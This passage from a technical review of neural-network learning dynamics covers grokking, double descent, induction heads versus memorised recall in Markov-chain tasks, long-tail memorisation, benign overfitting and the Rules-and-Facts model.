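| Below capacity and near the critical size | Semi-grokking | Memorises everything, then generalises partly |
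| Below capacity and above the critical size | Grokking | Memorises everything, then switches to the rule |

"Ungrokking" here includes networks that never learned the rule, whereas Varma and colleagues used the word for networks that lose a rule they had learned. Progression also differs from grokking in that the weight norm rises when a network adopts the rule because it cannot memorise all the training examples, and falls in grokking, where the network adopts the rule because the rule needs smaller weights.

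Huang and colleagues assume that a network with enough capacity memorises first, so the map doesn't account for Song and Ye's networks that had spare capacity and still generalised immediately. Efficiency can predict which solution remains at the end, but which solution appears first depends on how quickly the network learns each one.

Having other material to memorise can considerably delay learning the rule. Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition examples with at least as many subtraction examples that had random labels. Networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger before they generalised well on addition. Giving each task its own part of the feed-forward layer, the ordinary network inside a transformer, greatly reduced the size needed. This suggests the two tasks competed for shared weights, although the random labels also used up capacity.

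### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) places the peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which training error first reaches zero.

A linear model shows why that point is a problem. With as many weights as training examples, usually only one setting of the weights fits the data exactly, and it also fits the noise, often with very large weights. With more weights than examples, infinitely many settings fit, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest overall weights. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an image classifier. As the model grew, its effective number of dimensions rose up to the threshold and then fell, so larger models could be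 more compressible.

Huang and colleagues explain double descent as a network moving between their regimes as its size increases. With little data, larger networks do better at first because they still cannot store every example and have to learn part of the rule. Once a network is large enough to memorise everything more efficiently than it can implement the rule, test accuracy drops. At a still larger size, the rule becomes the more efficient solution and accuracy recovers. With enough data, the network moves directly from progression to grokking as it grows, so accuracy should not drop.

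Their experiments followed this pattern. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy fell to zero for widths between 24 and 40. With 3,000, it dipped less, between widths 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it didn't dip. The theory also predicts a deeper dip for a harder rule, because a harder rule raises the critical dataset size. When they replaced $a + b$ with $(a+b)^2$ and kept 3,000 examples, accuracy fell to zero at width 24. Song and Ye's main experiments used at least 4,656 training examples, which may be why accuracy didn't dip in them, though the task and architecture also differed.

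Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, had earlier proposed that model size and training time have similar effects, because more of either lets a network reach solutions that are slow to learn. In their experiments on division modulo 97, small networks memorised without generalising, while larger ones learned the rule within the same 400,000 steps. Song and Ye found almost the reverse, with small networks generalising immediately. Different training settings may explain the disagreement, since Davies and colleagues used 100,000 times less weight decay than Song and Ye.

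With noisy labels, the peak in test loss comes largely from relying on a single network. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained classifiers on CIFAR10 with 20% of the labels randomised. Individual networks had a sharp peak near the threshold, but it disappeared when they averaged the predictions of networks from a noisy form of training designed to sample many plausible solutions. With entirely random labels, individual networks near the threshold gave confident but arbitrary answers to unseen images, and their average test loss was 8.66. The averaged prediction had a loss of 2.30, the same as guessing uniformly among the ten classes.

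Morris and colleagues found double descent in language models when they varied the amount of data instead of the model's size. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them. This sharing may be one way to reach a generalising solution, but Song and Ye's results show that a network can reach one in another way while it still has spare capacity.

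Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent rarely matters in practice, because ordinary regularisation suppresses it and studies of increasingly large language models generally do not show it. Models' limited capacity is another reason. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, so it would be far past the double descent peak even if the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size.

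Test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. Chou and colleagues traced one such case to an unusual training recipe that damaged the network's features, so a second fall does not always mean that the network has replaced memorised answers with a rule.

### Storing data points or features

In the experiments so far, test accuracy or loss had to reveal which solution a network was using. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, built a model at the AI company Anthropic that was small enough for them to see the difference directly. Each input had 10,000 features, and each feature was active in about one input in a thousand. The model had to compress the input to two numbers and then reconstruct it:

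$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h+b)$$

Two numbers define a point in a plane, so the researchers could draw what the model stored. With a small training set, the compressed training examples formed the corners of a regular polygon, one corner per example, while the feature directions looked disordered. With a large training set, five features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the others. The model used superposition in both cases, to store data points when the training set was small and features when it was large.

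Between these two regimes, the arrangement was irregular, and test loss clearly rose before falling again as the dataset grew. The labels had no noise because the target was the input itself. Two independent replications found the same transition, one of them with a tenth as many features. In the other, by Adam Jermyn, the transition came at a larger dataset size than in the original, and nobody identified why.

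Jermyn also tested what determines when models start to represent features. Stronger weight decay did not bring the switch forward, though it should have if the cause were a shortage of room for data points, because weight decay limits the size of the weights. Models that differed in how often features were active all switched once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. The result was less tidy in models that compressed the input to more than two numbers. Still, it suggests that a network may store examples simply because it has not yet seen enough of them to tell the underlying features apart.

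A model can store individual examples and features at the same time. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the model stored that example and four features, with the example taking the place of the fifth.

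## Recalling answers or inferring them from context

Nguyen and Reddy inferred the race between memorising and in-context learning from the network's behaviour, without tracing the circuits. Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced such circuits in a two-layer transformer trained to predict random sequences (*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, 2026).

### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

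A Markov chain moves at random between a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Gibson and colleagues drew *K* ten-state chains at random and kept them fixed. Every training sequence contained up to 256 states from one of these chains. The network had to predict each next state without a label identifying the chain.

The network can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for chains outside the training set, or it can work out which stored chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities. Either approach can use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states, so there are four methods in total.

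For example, suppose the network has stored two chains, each with only two states, A and B. One chain switches state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The network then sees the sequence A B A B A B A.

| Strategy | What it uses | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| State counting | How often each state has occurred | 0.44 |
| Pair counting | Which states have followed the current one | 0.80 |
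| State-based recall | The stored chain that best fits the state frequencies | 0.50 |
| Pair-based recall | The stored chain that best fits the pairs | 0.90 |

State-based recall fails here because both chains spend half their time in each state. Pair counting gives a possible next state the probability

$$\frac{m+1}{n+C}$$

where *n* is how often something has followed the current state, *m* is how often that was the state in question, and *C* is the number of states. In the example, this is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2). The two recall strategies count as memorising solutions although they work on new sequences, because they help only with the chains in the training set.

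Gibson and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of the four ideal strategies throughout training. Every network began with state counting. With few chains, it moved to state-based recall and then gradually to pair-based recall. With many chains, it jumped to pair counting. With an intermediate number of chains, it learned pair counting and later replaced it with pair-based recall. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had already reported these four phases.

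### An induction head and a circuit that recognises chains

Each layer of the transformer had one attention head followed by a feed-forward layer. To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a graph in which each component passes vectors to later ones. They replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They then cut all the unimportant connections at once to check that the remaining ones were enough.

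In state counting, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence and the feed-forward layer turns the average into logits. State-based recall starts from the same average but combines it with the current state and uses both feed-forward layers to retrieve the stored probabilities.

Pair counting uses a circuit called an induction head. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies its state, so a B that follows an A also stores that A. In the second layer, the current A attends to the positions that store a preceding A. Those positions hold the states that followed A earlier, and averaging them gives the pair frequencies.

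Pair-based recall also begins with attention to the previous state. The first feed-forward layer then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence instead of looking for matches. The average, called a task vector, indicates which chain produced the sequence. The second feed-forward layer combines it with the current state to retrieve the right probabilities. The pair vectors cannot be sums of one vector per state, because their average would then depend only on how common each state is. It would be practically the same for a long sequence that repeats A B as for one that repeats A A B B.

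To test this interpretation, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities. This also worked in networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, where the circuit was less tidy and needed many more connections to preserve the predictions than with 32 chains.

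The circuit for recognising chains can also generalise. The researchers forced the second layer to attend evenly to every position, which rules out an induction head. All four phases still appeared if the network's vectors had about 100 entries, one for each possible pair of states. With enough chains in training, the network could then obtain the pair frequencies of an unfamiliar chain from the task vector. A circuit's layout therefore does not determine whether it memorises or generalises.

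### How the induction head gets started

Pair counting appears abruptly, after a long period in which the network only counts states. Gibson and colleagues reduced the network to a version in which two numbers mattered: δ, the strength with which the first layer attends to the previous state, and β, the strength with which the second layer attends to matches. If the loss depended only on the product of β and δ, the gradient would be zero when both were zero. Two slight regularities in the data provide a push in the right direction:

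$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3N}$$

Here *N* is the length of the sequence, $H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$, *F* is about 0.08, and *I* is a positive number that depends on the chains.

The push on δ arises because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to a state after two steps, so the previous state is a weak clue to the next one. The push on β arises because the first layer's running average contains slightly more of the current state at positions just after that state has occurred. The clue behind δ reaches the output by a direct path from the first layer, which helps the induction head to form even though the finished head doesn't use it.

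As the theory predicts, δ grew with the square of time instead of in proportion to it when the researchers resampled the second-to-last state, which removes the push on δ. The equations also imply that formation time is proportional to $N/\ln N$, so sequences of 1,024 states should take about 3.2 times as long as sequences of 256. This held for plain gradient descent in simplified networks, but not with the optimiser and position encoding of the main network. The relationship also depends on the task. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that formation time grew with the square of the context length.

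### A race sets the first threshold

Networks switched from recall to pair counting at about 94 chains. Of 64 networks trained on exactly 94 chains, some formed an induction head early, and the others still had none after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold as a race. More chains take longer to memorise, while an induction head takes about the same time however many there are. To see how a small lead can decide the outcome, suppose that the network mixes the predictions of the two circuits:

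$$\hat p=\vartheta\,p_{\text{pairs}}+(1-\vartheta)\,p_{\text{recall}}$$

Each *p* is the probability given to the state that actually comes next. Gradient descent raises ϑ when pair counting predicts better and lowers it when recall does. The gradient for the pair-counting circuit is proportional to ϑ, and the gradient for the recall circuit is proportional to 1 − ϑ. If recall is ahead and ϑ has fallen to 0.1, recall receives nine times as much gradient from the mixture as pair counting does. The shared error signal has the same effect on circuits whose logits add.

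If the threshold comes from a race, changing how fast either circuit is learned should move it. In one experiment, the researchers cut the gradient for attending to the previous state to a tenth, without changing the forward pass. This slowed the learning of the induction head and roughly doubled the threshold. In another, they gave the second feed-forward layer the identity of the chain behind each sequence, which sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold.

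Reducing the gradient gives better evidence than supplying the chain's identity. Ideal state-based recall gets worse as the number of chains grows and eventually falls behind pair counting, so the switch could simply reflect which strategy predicts better. But slowing one circuit's learning moved the threshold without changing the quality of either finished strategy. Supplying the chain's identity makes recall both more accurate and faster to learn, so its effect is harder to interpret.

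Variety can also matter when the number of chains stays the same. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) studies a task in which a one-layer transformer must copy whatever followed the first appearance of a special symbol. Training provably leads to an induction head if the distance between the symbol's two appearances varies enough. With too little variation, the network learns to copy from fixed positions and fails on new arrangements.

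### Why generalisation can fade

With more than 94 training chains, many networks drifted from pair counting into pair-based recall and lost the ability to predict unfamiliar chains. In grokking, networks move the other way, from memorisation to a rule, because both solutions fit the training data and the rule needs smaller weights. Here, recall has a lower training loss. With 128 chains, ideal pair-based recall is close to its best after about 100 states, because it only has to tell the stored chains apart. Pair counting needs about 10,000 states to do comparably well, because it has to estimate every probability from scratch.

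In-context learning also faded in a small transformer described in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025). When this ability was at its peak, the network's weights resembled a known construction for it, but by the end of training they no longer did. This suggests that training had removed the circuit, although the weights alone may not show what remains.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why the rule can come first even though memory fits better. They describe a network's predictions as a weighted average of those of an ideal memory and an ideal rule. After *t* training steps, the two weights satisfy

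$$\ln\frac{w_{\text{memory}}}{w_{\text{rule}}}=\gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C$$

where $\Delta L$ is the memory's advantage in training loss and $\Delta C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the network behaves like the rule. The first term keeps growing, and the memory takes over at

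$$t^*=\left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the takeover time. Storing more tasks makes the memory more complex, and in the experiments the takeover time grew faster than the number of tasks. Wider feed-forward layers favoured the memory, and the formula fits this result with a smaller complexity penalty.

The formula has only three fitted constants, yet it closely matched the behaviour of transformers in three settings, including a version of Nguyen and Reddy's task. Because it describes only behaviour, a close fit does not prove that two separate circuits produce the average.

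### A limit on how many chains a network can store

Gibson and colleagues propose that with enough chains, recall never takes over. They measured the time from when pair counting appeared until the training loss fell below the lowest level pair counting could achieve. This time grew with the number of chains, $K$, roughly as $1/(7{,}000-K)^2$, which becomes infinite at 7,000 chains. By this formula, the takeover takes four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000.

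A second estimate came from counting the chains on which the trained network beat pair counting. Beyond about 256 chains, the network memorised only some of them. A straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

A storage limit in this range is plausible because 7,000 chains, each with 90 independent probabilities, have 630,000 in total, while the second feed-forward layer has only about 33,000 weights. To find what caused the limit, the researchers built a reduced network with only the circuit for recognising chains. Removing a layer from the part that retrieves the stored probabilities lowered the limit about tenfold, but changing the depth of the part that encodes pairs had little effect. It therefore seems easier for the network to tell the chains apart than to retrieve the probabilities it has stored for each one.

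The exact limit is an extrapolation, because a finite training run cannot show whether recall would take over very slowly or never. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks kept drifting slowly towards memory even when the number of tasks was high. The existence of two thresholds still helps explain why speed seems to matter in some experiments and capacity in others. In this task, speed determines whether pair counting forms at all, and capacity determines whether recall can later replace it.

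### A hybrid of recall and copying

In the image task that Singh and colleagues used, the network first copied labels from the sequence and later switched to the hybrid method of recalling a label and then finding it in the sequence. Each training sequence contained two labelled images of handwritten characters and a third, the query, which the network had to label. One of the two labelled images always belonged to the query's class. Each of the 12,800 classes had 20 images and kept the same label throughout training.

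On ordinary sequences, copying and the hybrid method give the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence. A network that copies then gives the label now next to the matching image, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. Copying dominated after about 3 million training sequences. Both methods were present until about 20 million, as the answers on the swapped sequences shifted from the copied label to the remembered one.

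The final method relied on context as well as recall. When the correct label was missing from the sequence, the network found it in 0.08% of cases, even after a much longer run, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all the labels. When the correct label was present but next to an image of the wrong class, the network chose it over the other label in 98.7% of cases.

### A shared second layer and a contested first layer

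In both methods, second-layer heads attend to a label and copy it to the output. The copying method uses an induction head, in which each label attends to the image before it in the first layer, so the second layer can find the label whose image resembles the query. In the hybrid method, each label attends to itself in the first layer. Singh and colleagues suspect that this layer then converts the label into something like a typical image of its class, but they could not verify this directly.

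Swapping layers between stages of training showed that the switch from copying to the hybrid method happened almost entirely in the first layer. The researchers took versions of the network saved throughout training and replaced the second layer of each with the one from the end of training. Except for versions from the earliest stage, the altered networks behaved almost like the originals. Versions from the period when copying dominated still copied, although their new second layer came from a network that had stopped doing so. The researchers also combined the first layer from one point in training with second layers from later points, and the network still behaved as it had at the earlier point.

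The borrowed second layer that helped new networks learn to copy came from a network that had once copied, so it might have kept something from that time. To rule this out, the researchers trained a network on sequences that allowed only the hybrid method. Second layers saved after about 10 to 32 million sequences still helped a new network learn to copy. Earlier and later ones did not, probably because the earlier ones had not yet formed and the later ones had become too specialised.

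The hybrid method does not depend on copying in the same way. When the researchers prevented the first layer from attending to the previous position, copying never appeared, but the hybrid method still developed at about its usual pace. In the original run, copying relied on three first-layer heads. When the researchers disabled those heads from the start and trained again from the same initial weights, other heads took over and copying appeared only slightly later, so it did not depend on a lucky set of initial weights.

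### Making copying last

The mathematical model by Singh and colleagues reproduces the rise and fall of copying. It consists of four lists of numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, that gradient descent adjusts towards target values marked with stars. Copying uses *a*, *b* and *c*, and the hybrid method uses *d*, *b* and *c*. The shared lists *b* and *c* stand for the second layer, and *a* and *d* for the two uses of the first. The errors of the two methods are

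$$E_{\text{copy}}=\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2$$

$$E_{\text{hybrid}}=\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2$$

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the next. The loss is

$$L=\left(E_{\text{copy}}+\mu\right)E_{\text{hybrid}}+\alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

In the simulation, μ and α were both 0.1. The list *d* had 160 numbers and the others had 20 each, which made the hybrid method slower to learn.

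Both methods improve *b* and *c*, and copying then improves faster because *a* is short. As copying improves, the bracketed term in the loss shrinks, but μ keeps it from reaching zero, so the hybrid method continues to improve. As the hybrid method's error approaches zero, little gradient remains to hold *a* at its target, and the penalty on having both *a* and *d* pushes *a* to zero. When the researchers set μ to zero, copying formed first and lasted.

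The researchers designed this loss to make copying fade, so the fading itself is weak support for it. Better evidence comes from a small, unexpected setback in the simulation, where the hybrid method briefly got worse just as copying was almost complete. When the researchers looked again at the transformer's loss, they found a similar setback.

The number μ represents a lasting disadvantage of copying. In the transformer, such a disadvantage could come from the images, because the matching image was usually a different drawing of the same character, while the label was always the same. Singh and colleagues removed this difference by making the matching image identical to the query, and copying then remained dominant to the end of training.

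The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, but the comparison is less conclusive because copying had only partly faded in that model without the change. Results from long runs can also be misleading. In a two-layer network with feed-forward layers and only five images per class, copying faded and then returned.

### When circuits can be treated as independent

If two circuits compete only for the error signal, removing one should let the other form at least as fast as before. The induction heads in the Markov-chain task are consistent with this. Above the first threshold, they took about the same time to form whether or not the network could later memorise the chains. But copying in the image task formed much more slowly when the data ruled out the hybrid method, which is inconsistent with competition for the error signal alone. A model of two independent circuits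 can predict the result for induction heads but not the one for copying.

Circuits can pass the test even if they share weights. In the Markov-chain network, state-based recall needs the first attention layer to average over the whole sequence, but pair counting needs it to attend to the previous state. A model of a race still works because this conflict also makes each circuit hold back the other. Pair-based recall, in contrast, uses the same attention to the previous state as pair counting, so a network that has learned pair counting already has part of the circuit that may later replace it. Gibson and colleagues did not exchange layers between networks, so it is unknown whether this shared part speeds up the replacement.

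Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, worked out both kinds of case in transformers that have only attention layers. In the simpler case, a memory links common symbols to their usual partners, and an induction head finds the partner in the context. Once the memory is complete, it multiplies the induction head's gradient by approximately

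$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of questions about rare symbols, which the memory cannot answer, and $f_v$ is the share of the remaining questions where the context contradicts the memory. With 10% rare symbols and 5% contradictions, the induction head receives 14.5% of its usual gradient. Here the two circuits can be treated as independent, and the data alone determine how much one slows the other.

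In a three-layer network, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The first two versions share their first step and seemed to help each other. The third uses the same layers differently and competed with both. Because of these interactions, a version's own initial strength did not reliably predict whether it would form. The version in layers 1 and 2 formed only if part of the version in layers 2 and 3 also started out strong, perhaps because that strong start held back the version in layers 1 and 3.

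It is therefore reasonable to treat two circuits as independent if each forms about as fast alone as alongside the other, ignoring any slowdown that occurs because the other reduces the error signal. When two circuits share a component, one helps the other develop if both need the component in the same form and it is hard to learn. If they need it in different forms, sharing it increases the competition between them.

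### Both kinds of circuit in language models

Language models of any size form induction heads early in training if they have at least two layers and several heads per layer, as *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) recounts. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

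Language models also have function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the prompt's task, much like the task vectors in the Markov-chain network. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares these heads with induction heads in three models. Removing function-vector heads did more harm when the prompt gave a few worked examples of a task. Removing induction heads did more to reduce the general benefit of a longer context, and the harm was greater later in the text.

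Trained language models therefore use both kinds of head, for partly different purposes. Removing heads after training cannot show whether one kind helped the other to form. Testing this would require experiments like swapping layers in the image task, using copies of a language model saved during training.

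## When rules and memorised facts can both be kept

A network that has learned a complete rule for modular addition doesn't need stored answers. Most data are less regular. To handle both irregular verbs and verbs it hasn't seen, for example, a network needs memorised exceptions as well as a rule. Memorised examples can even help a network with new inputs, and under the right conditions they do little harm to the rule.

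### Why rare examples are worth memorising

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts from the fact that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as particular species seen from particular angles. A few are common and many are rare, so the data has a long tail. A training set therefore includes many subpopulations with only one example each. If the network cannot predict that example's label from the rest of the data, it has to memorise the label to do well on the subpopulation.

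Some of these single examples belong to subpopulations that will turn up again, while others are outliers, and one example isn't enough to determine which. Suppose 1,000 training examples are drawn from 100 rare subpopulations that each make up 0.1% of all data, 10,000 outlier subpopulations that each make up 0.001%, and some common ones. On average, about 37 of the rare subpopulations and 99 of the outliers appear exactly once. Memorising the 37 lets the network answer 3.7% of future inputs, and memorising the 99 adds only 0.1%. But the network has to memorise all 136 to guarantee the 3.7%.

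In Feldman's theory, each single example that a network fails to fit adds at least

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f^2(1-f)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[f(1-f)^{n-1}\right]}$$

to its expected error, where *n* is the number of training examples and *f* is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. This is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once, about 0.028% in the illustration. Feldman also calculated a more realistic case, with 50,000 kinds of item whose frequencies fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples would be the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that did not fit them would have an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable.

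The argument also applies to wrong labels, as long as the training label is still the one most likely to be right. It doesn't apply to a mislabelled example from a common subpopulation, because the network can infer the correct label from the other examples in that subpopulation. An example is "memorised" here if it has a high memorisation score. This is broader than a memorising solution in the strict sense, because storing the example also helps with similar ones.

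Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6 points.

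That difference is modest, and the high scorers included outliers and mislabelled images. More specific evidence comes from 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training image clearly improved accuracy on one test image of the same class. The pairs covered 1,462 test images, and for 1,298 of them only one training image had this effect. In most pairs the two images looked alike. The long-tail argument predicts this, but the 1,462 test images were only 2.9% of the test set.

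### Combining memorised parts

A stored example can also help with inputs that only partly resemble it. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to output the sum of the labels of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once in training. Each test input included two of these ten characters, which never appeared together in training.

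One network processed each image separately and added up the three results. Without weight decay, it memorised the training data and had a test loss of 0.18. With strong weight decay, its training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0245, but its test loss rose to 2.87. A network that took in the three images as a single picture had a test loss of about 23 both with and without weight decay. Memorising therefore helped only when the architecture let the network reuse each stored label separately. The test used the same ten images as training, so it measured how well the networks recombined stored answers, not whether they could recognise new drawings of the characters.

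Zhou and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear models. If a rare feature appears once in training, the model can usually learn its effect to within the noise in that example's label. The error on a new combination of rare features then grows roughly in proportion to how many are combined. They point out that memorising would hurt if the rare examples were mislabelled.

Reducing memorisation directly has had mixed effects. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an extra random label and trained an added output layer to predict it. They then penalised the rest of the network whenever this layer succeeded. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, even a weak penalty lowered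 test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorising helps when the training data include too few examples of some parts of the task. However, the two experiments also used different kinds of network, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the data alone.

### Benign overfitting

A network can fit noisy labels and still predict almost as well as possible on new inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in a linear model with more weights than training examples. Of all the settings that fit the data exactly, they studied the one with the smallest weights. Up to constant factors, the noise in the labels adds

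$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right)$$

to the error on new inputs. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, *n* is the number of examples, and *k* is the number of directions in which the inputs vary strongly. *R* is the effective number of remaining directions. If the inputs vary by $v_i$ in each of these, $R=(\sum v_i)^2/\sum v_i^2$, which is simply their number when all the $v_i$ are equal.

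With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, the expression gives 2% of the noise variance when *R* = 100,000 and 51% when *R* = 2,000. The model has to store the noise, and with many weak directions it can spread the noise thinly across them. A new input has only a small component in each, so the stored noise barely affects the prediction. If the weak directions have too much variance in total, though, the model will spread part of the real signal across them too.

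Learners can therefore fit the same noise and be harmed by it to different degrees. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proved that all learners that exactly fit their training labels store the same number of bits of label noise. They differ in how much of that noise affects their answers to new inputs. Nikolaou measures this with the entropy of the prediction at a new input over random draws of the training sample. The entropy is zero if every sample leads to the same answer.

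One example used 4,096 training points, with an average of 15% of the labels wrong. A learner that copied the label of the most similar training point had an error 12.5 percentage points above the minimum, because it also applied each wrong label to similar inputs. Another learner looked up the stored label for inputs it had seen and otherwise took a majority vote among related examples. Its error was 0.1 percentage points above the minimum. This second learner works like the modulo-five network with a lookup table that has no effect on unseen questions.

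The damage can also be confined to inputs close to the memorised ones. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of language models that recite the original answer to a well-known brainteaser after someone has changed its logic. The same models may still answer less similar problems well.

Benign overfitting has strict conditions. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the results for neural networks require inputs with far more dimensions than there are examples. When the number of dimensions is fixed, *Mind the spikes* (2023) shows that a broad class of methods cannot overfit benignly if the functions they learn stay reasonably smooth. The paper proposes taking a smooth function and adding a very narrow spike at each training point. The smooth part predicts answers for new inputs, and the spikes fit the training labels.

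Feldman and Zhang object that none of this explains why a network should memorise, because under the same conditions a regularised method that ignores the noise does just as well. That objection does not apply when the arbitrary labels are themselves worth keeping.

### The Rules-and-Facts model

In the Rules-and-Facts model, Farné and colleagues made storing arbitrary labels part of the task. Each input is a list of *d* random numbers. The rule, defined by a hidden list of weights, divides the inputs into two halves along a flat boundary and labels one half +1 and the other −1. A fraction ε of the training examples are facts, whose labels are chosen by coin toss, and the rest follow the rule. The inputs don't show which examples are facts. The theory describes very large problems with a fixed ratio α = *n*/*d* of training examples to input dimensions.

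Farné and colleagues measure a learner by two error rates. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which it disagrees with the rule, and the memorisation error is the share of facts in the training set that it gets wrong. Random guessing gives a generalisation error of 50%. A learner that followed the rule perfectly and stored no facts would have a memorisation error of 50%, since half of the facts' random labels match the rule by chance.

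The training data are the same as in a study of label noise, where a learner should ignore the random labels. Here it must memorise them as well as learn the rule.

### Why a linear model has to choose

A linear model has one weight per input dimension, and its predictions follow a single flat boundary. That boundary has to match the hidden one to recover the rule, but storing facts would require it to bend wherever a random label disagrees with the rule. Because a flat boundary cannot bend, the model tilts the whole boundary instead.

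With squared error and no regularisation, the model can fit every label only when α is at most 1. With 10% facts, its generalisation error in that range is never below about 36%, and it reaches 50% at α = 1, the double descent peak. With more data, the model recovers the rule better but gets some facts wrong. At α = 2.22 (two rule examples per dimension, plus the facts), it gets about 23% of new inputs and 20% of the facts wrong. The best regularisation lowers the error on new inputs to 21% but raises the error on facts to 24%.

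The hinge loss, which ignores safely correct answers, lets a linear model store more. When 10% of the examples are facts, the model can fit all labels up to an α of about 3.8. Even so, Farné and colleagues found no regularisation strength that made both errors reasonably low at α = 2.22.

Small networks that can learn nonlinear boundaries may also become less accurate on a rule as they learn its exceptions. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) trained networks with 32 hidden neurons on a rule with exceptions. They passed 60% accuracy on the rule after a median of 48 trials and on the exceptions after 144. When training began with simple examples, accuracy on the exceptions first fell to about 22%. As it recovered, accuracy on the rule dropped somewhat. People who learned the same task showed the same pattern.

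### How a kernel divides the work

A kernel method answers a question by comparing the input with every training input. Its prediction is

$$f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,K(\rho_i)$$

where $\rho_i$ measures the similarity of *x* to training input *i*, the kernel *K* turns that similarity into a weight, and training sets the coefficients $c_i$. This is also what a very wide network computes if its first layer stays at random values and only its last layer learns.

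Two different random inputs with many dimensions have a similarity close to 0, and an input has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself. Only the kernel's behaviour at these two points therefore matters, and two numbers describe it:

$$\mu_1^2=K'(0),\qquad \mu_\star^2=K(1)-K(0)-K'(0)$$

The first is the slope of the kernel at zero, which makes the prediction a linear function of the input. The second is the extra amount that appears only when an input meets its own stored copy. Leaving out a constant that has no effect on the errors, the prediction becomes

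$$f(x)=\mu_1^2\sum_i c_i\rho_i+\begin{cases}\mu_\star^2 c_j & \text{if } x \text{ is training input } j\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is new}\end{cases}$$

The linear part can carry the rule, and the rest is a lookup table that adds nothing on new inputs.

Kernel ridge regression, which combines squared error with a penalty of strength λ on the weights, chooses the coefficients so that

$$\mu_1^2\sum_i c_i\rho_{ij}+(\mu_\star^2+\lambda)\,c_j=y_j$$

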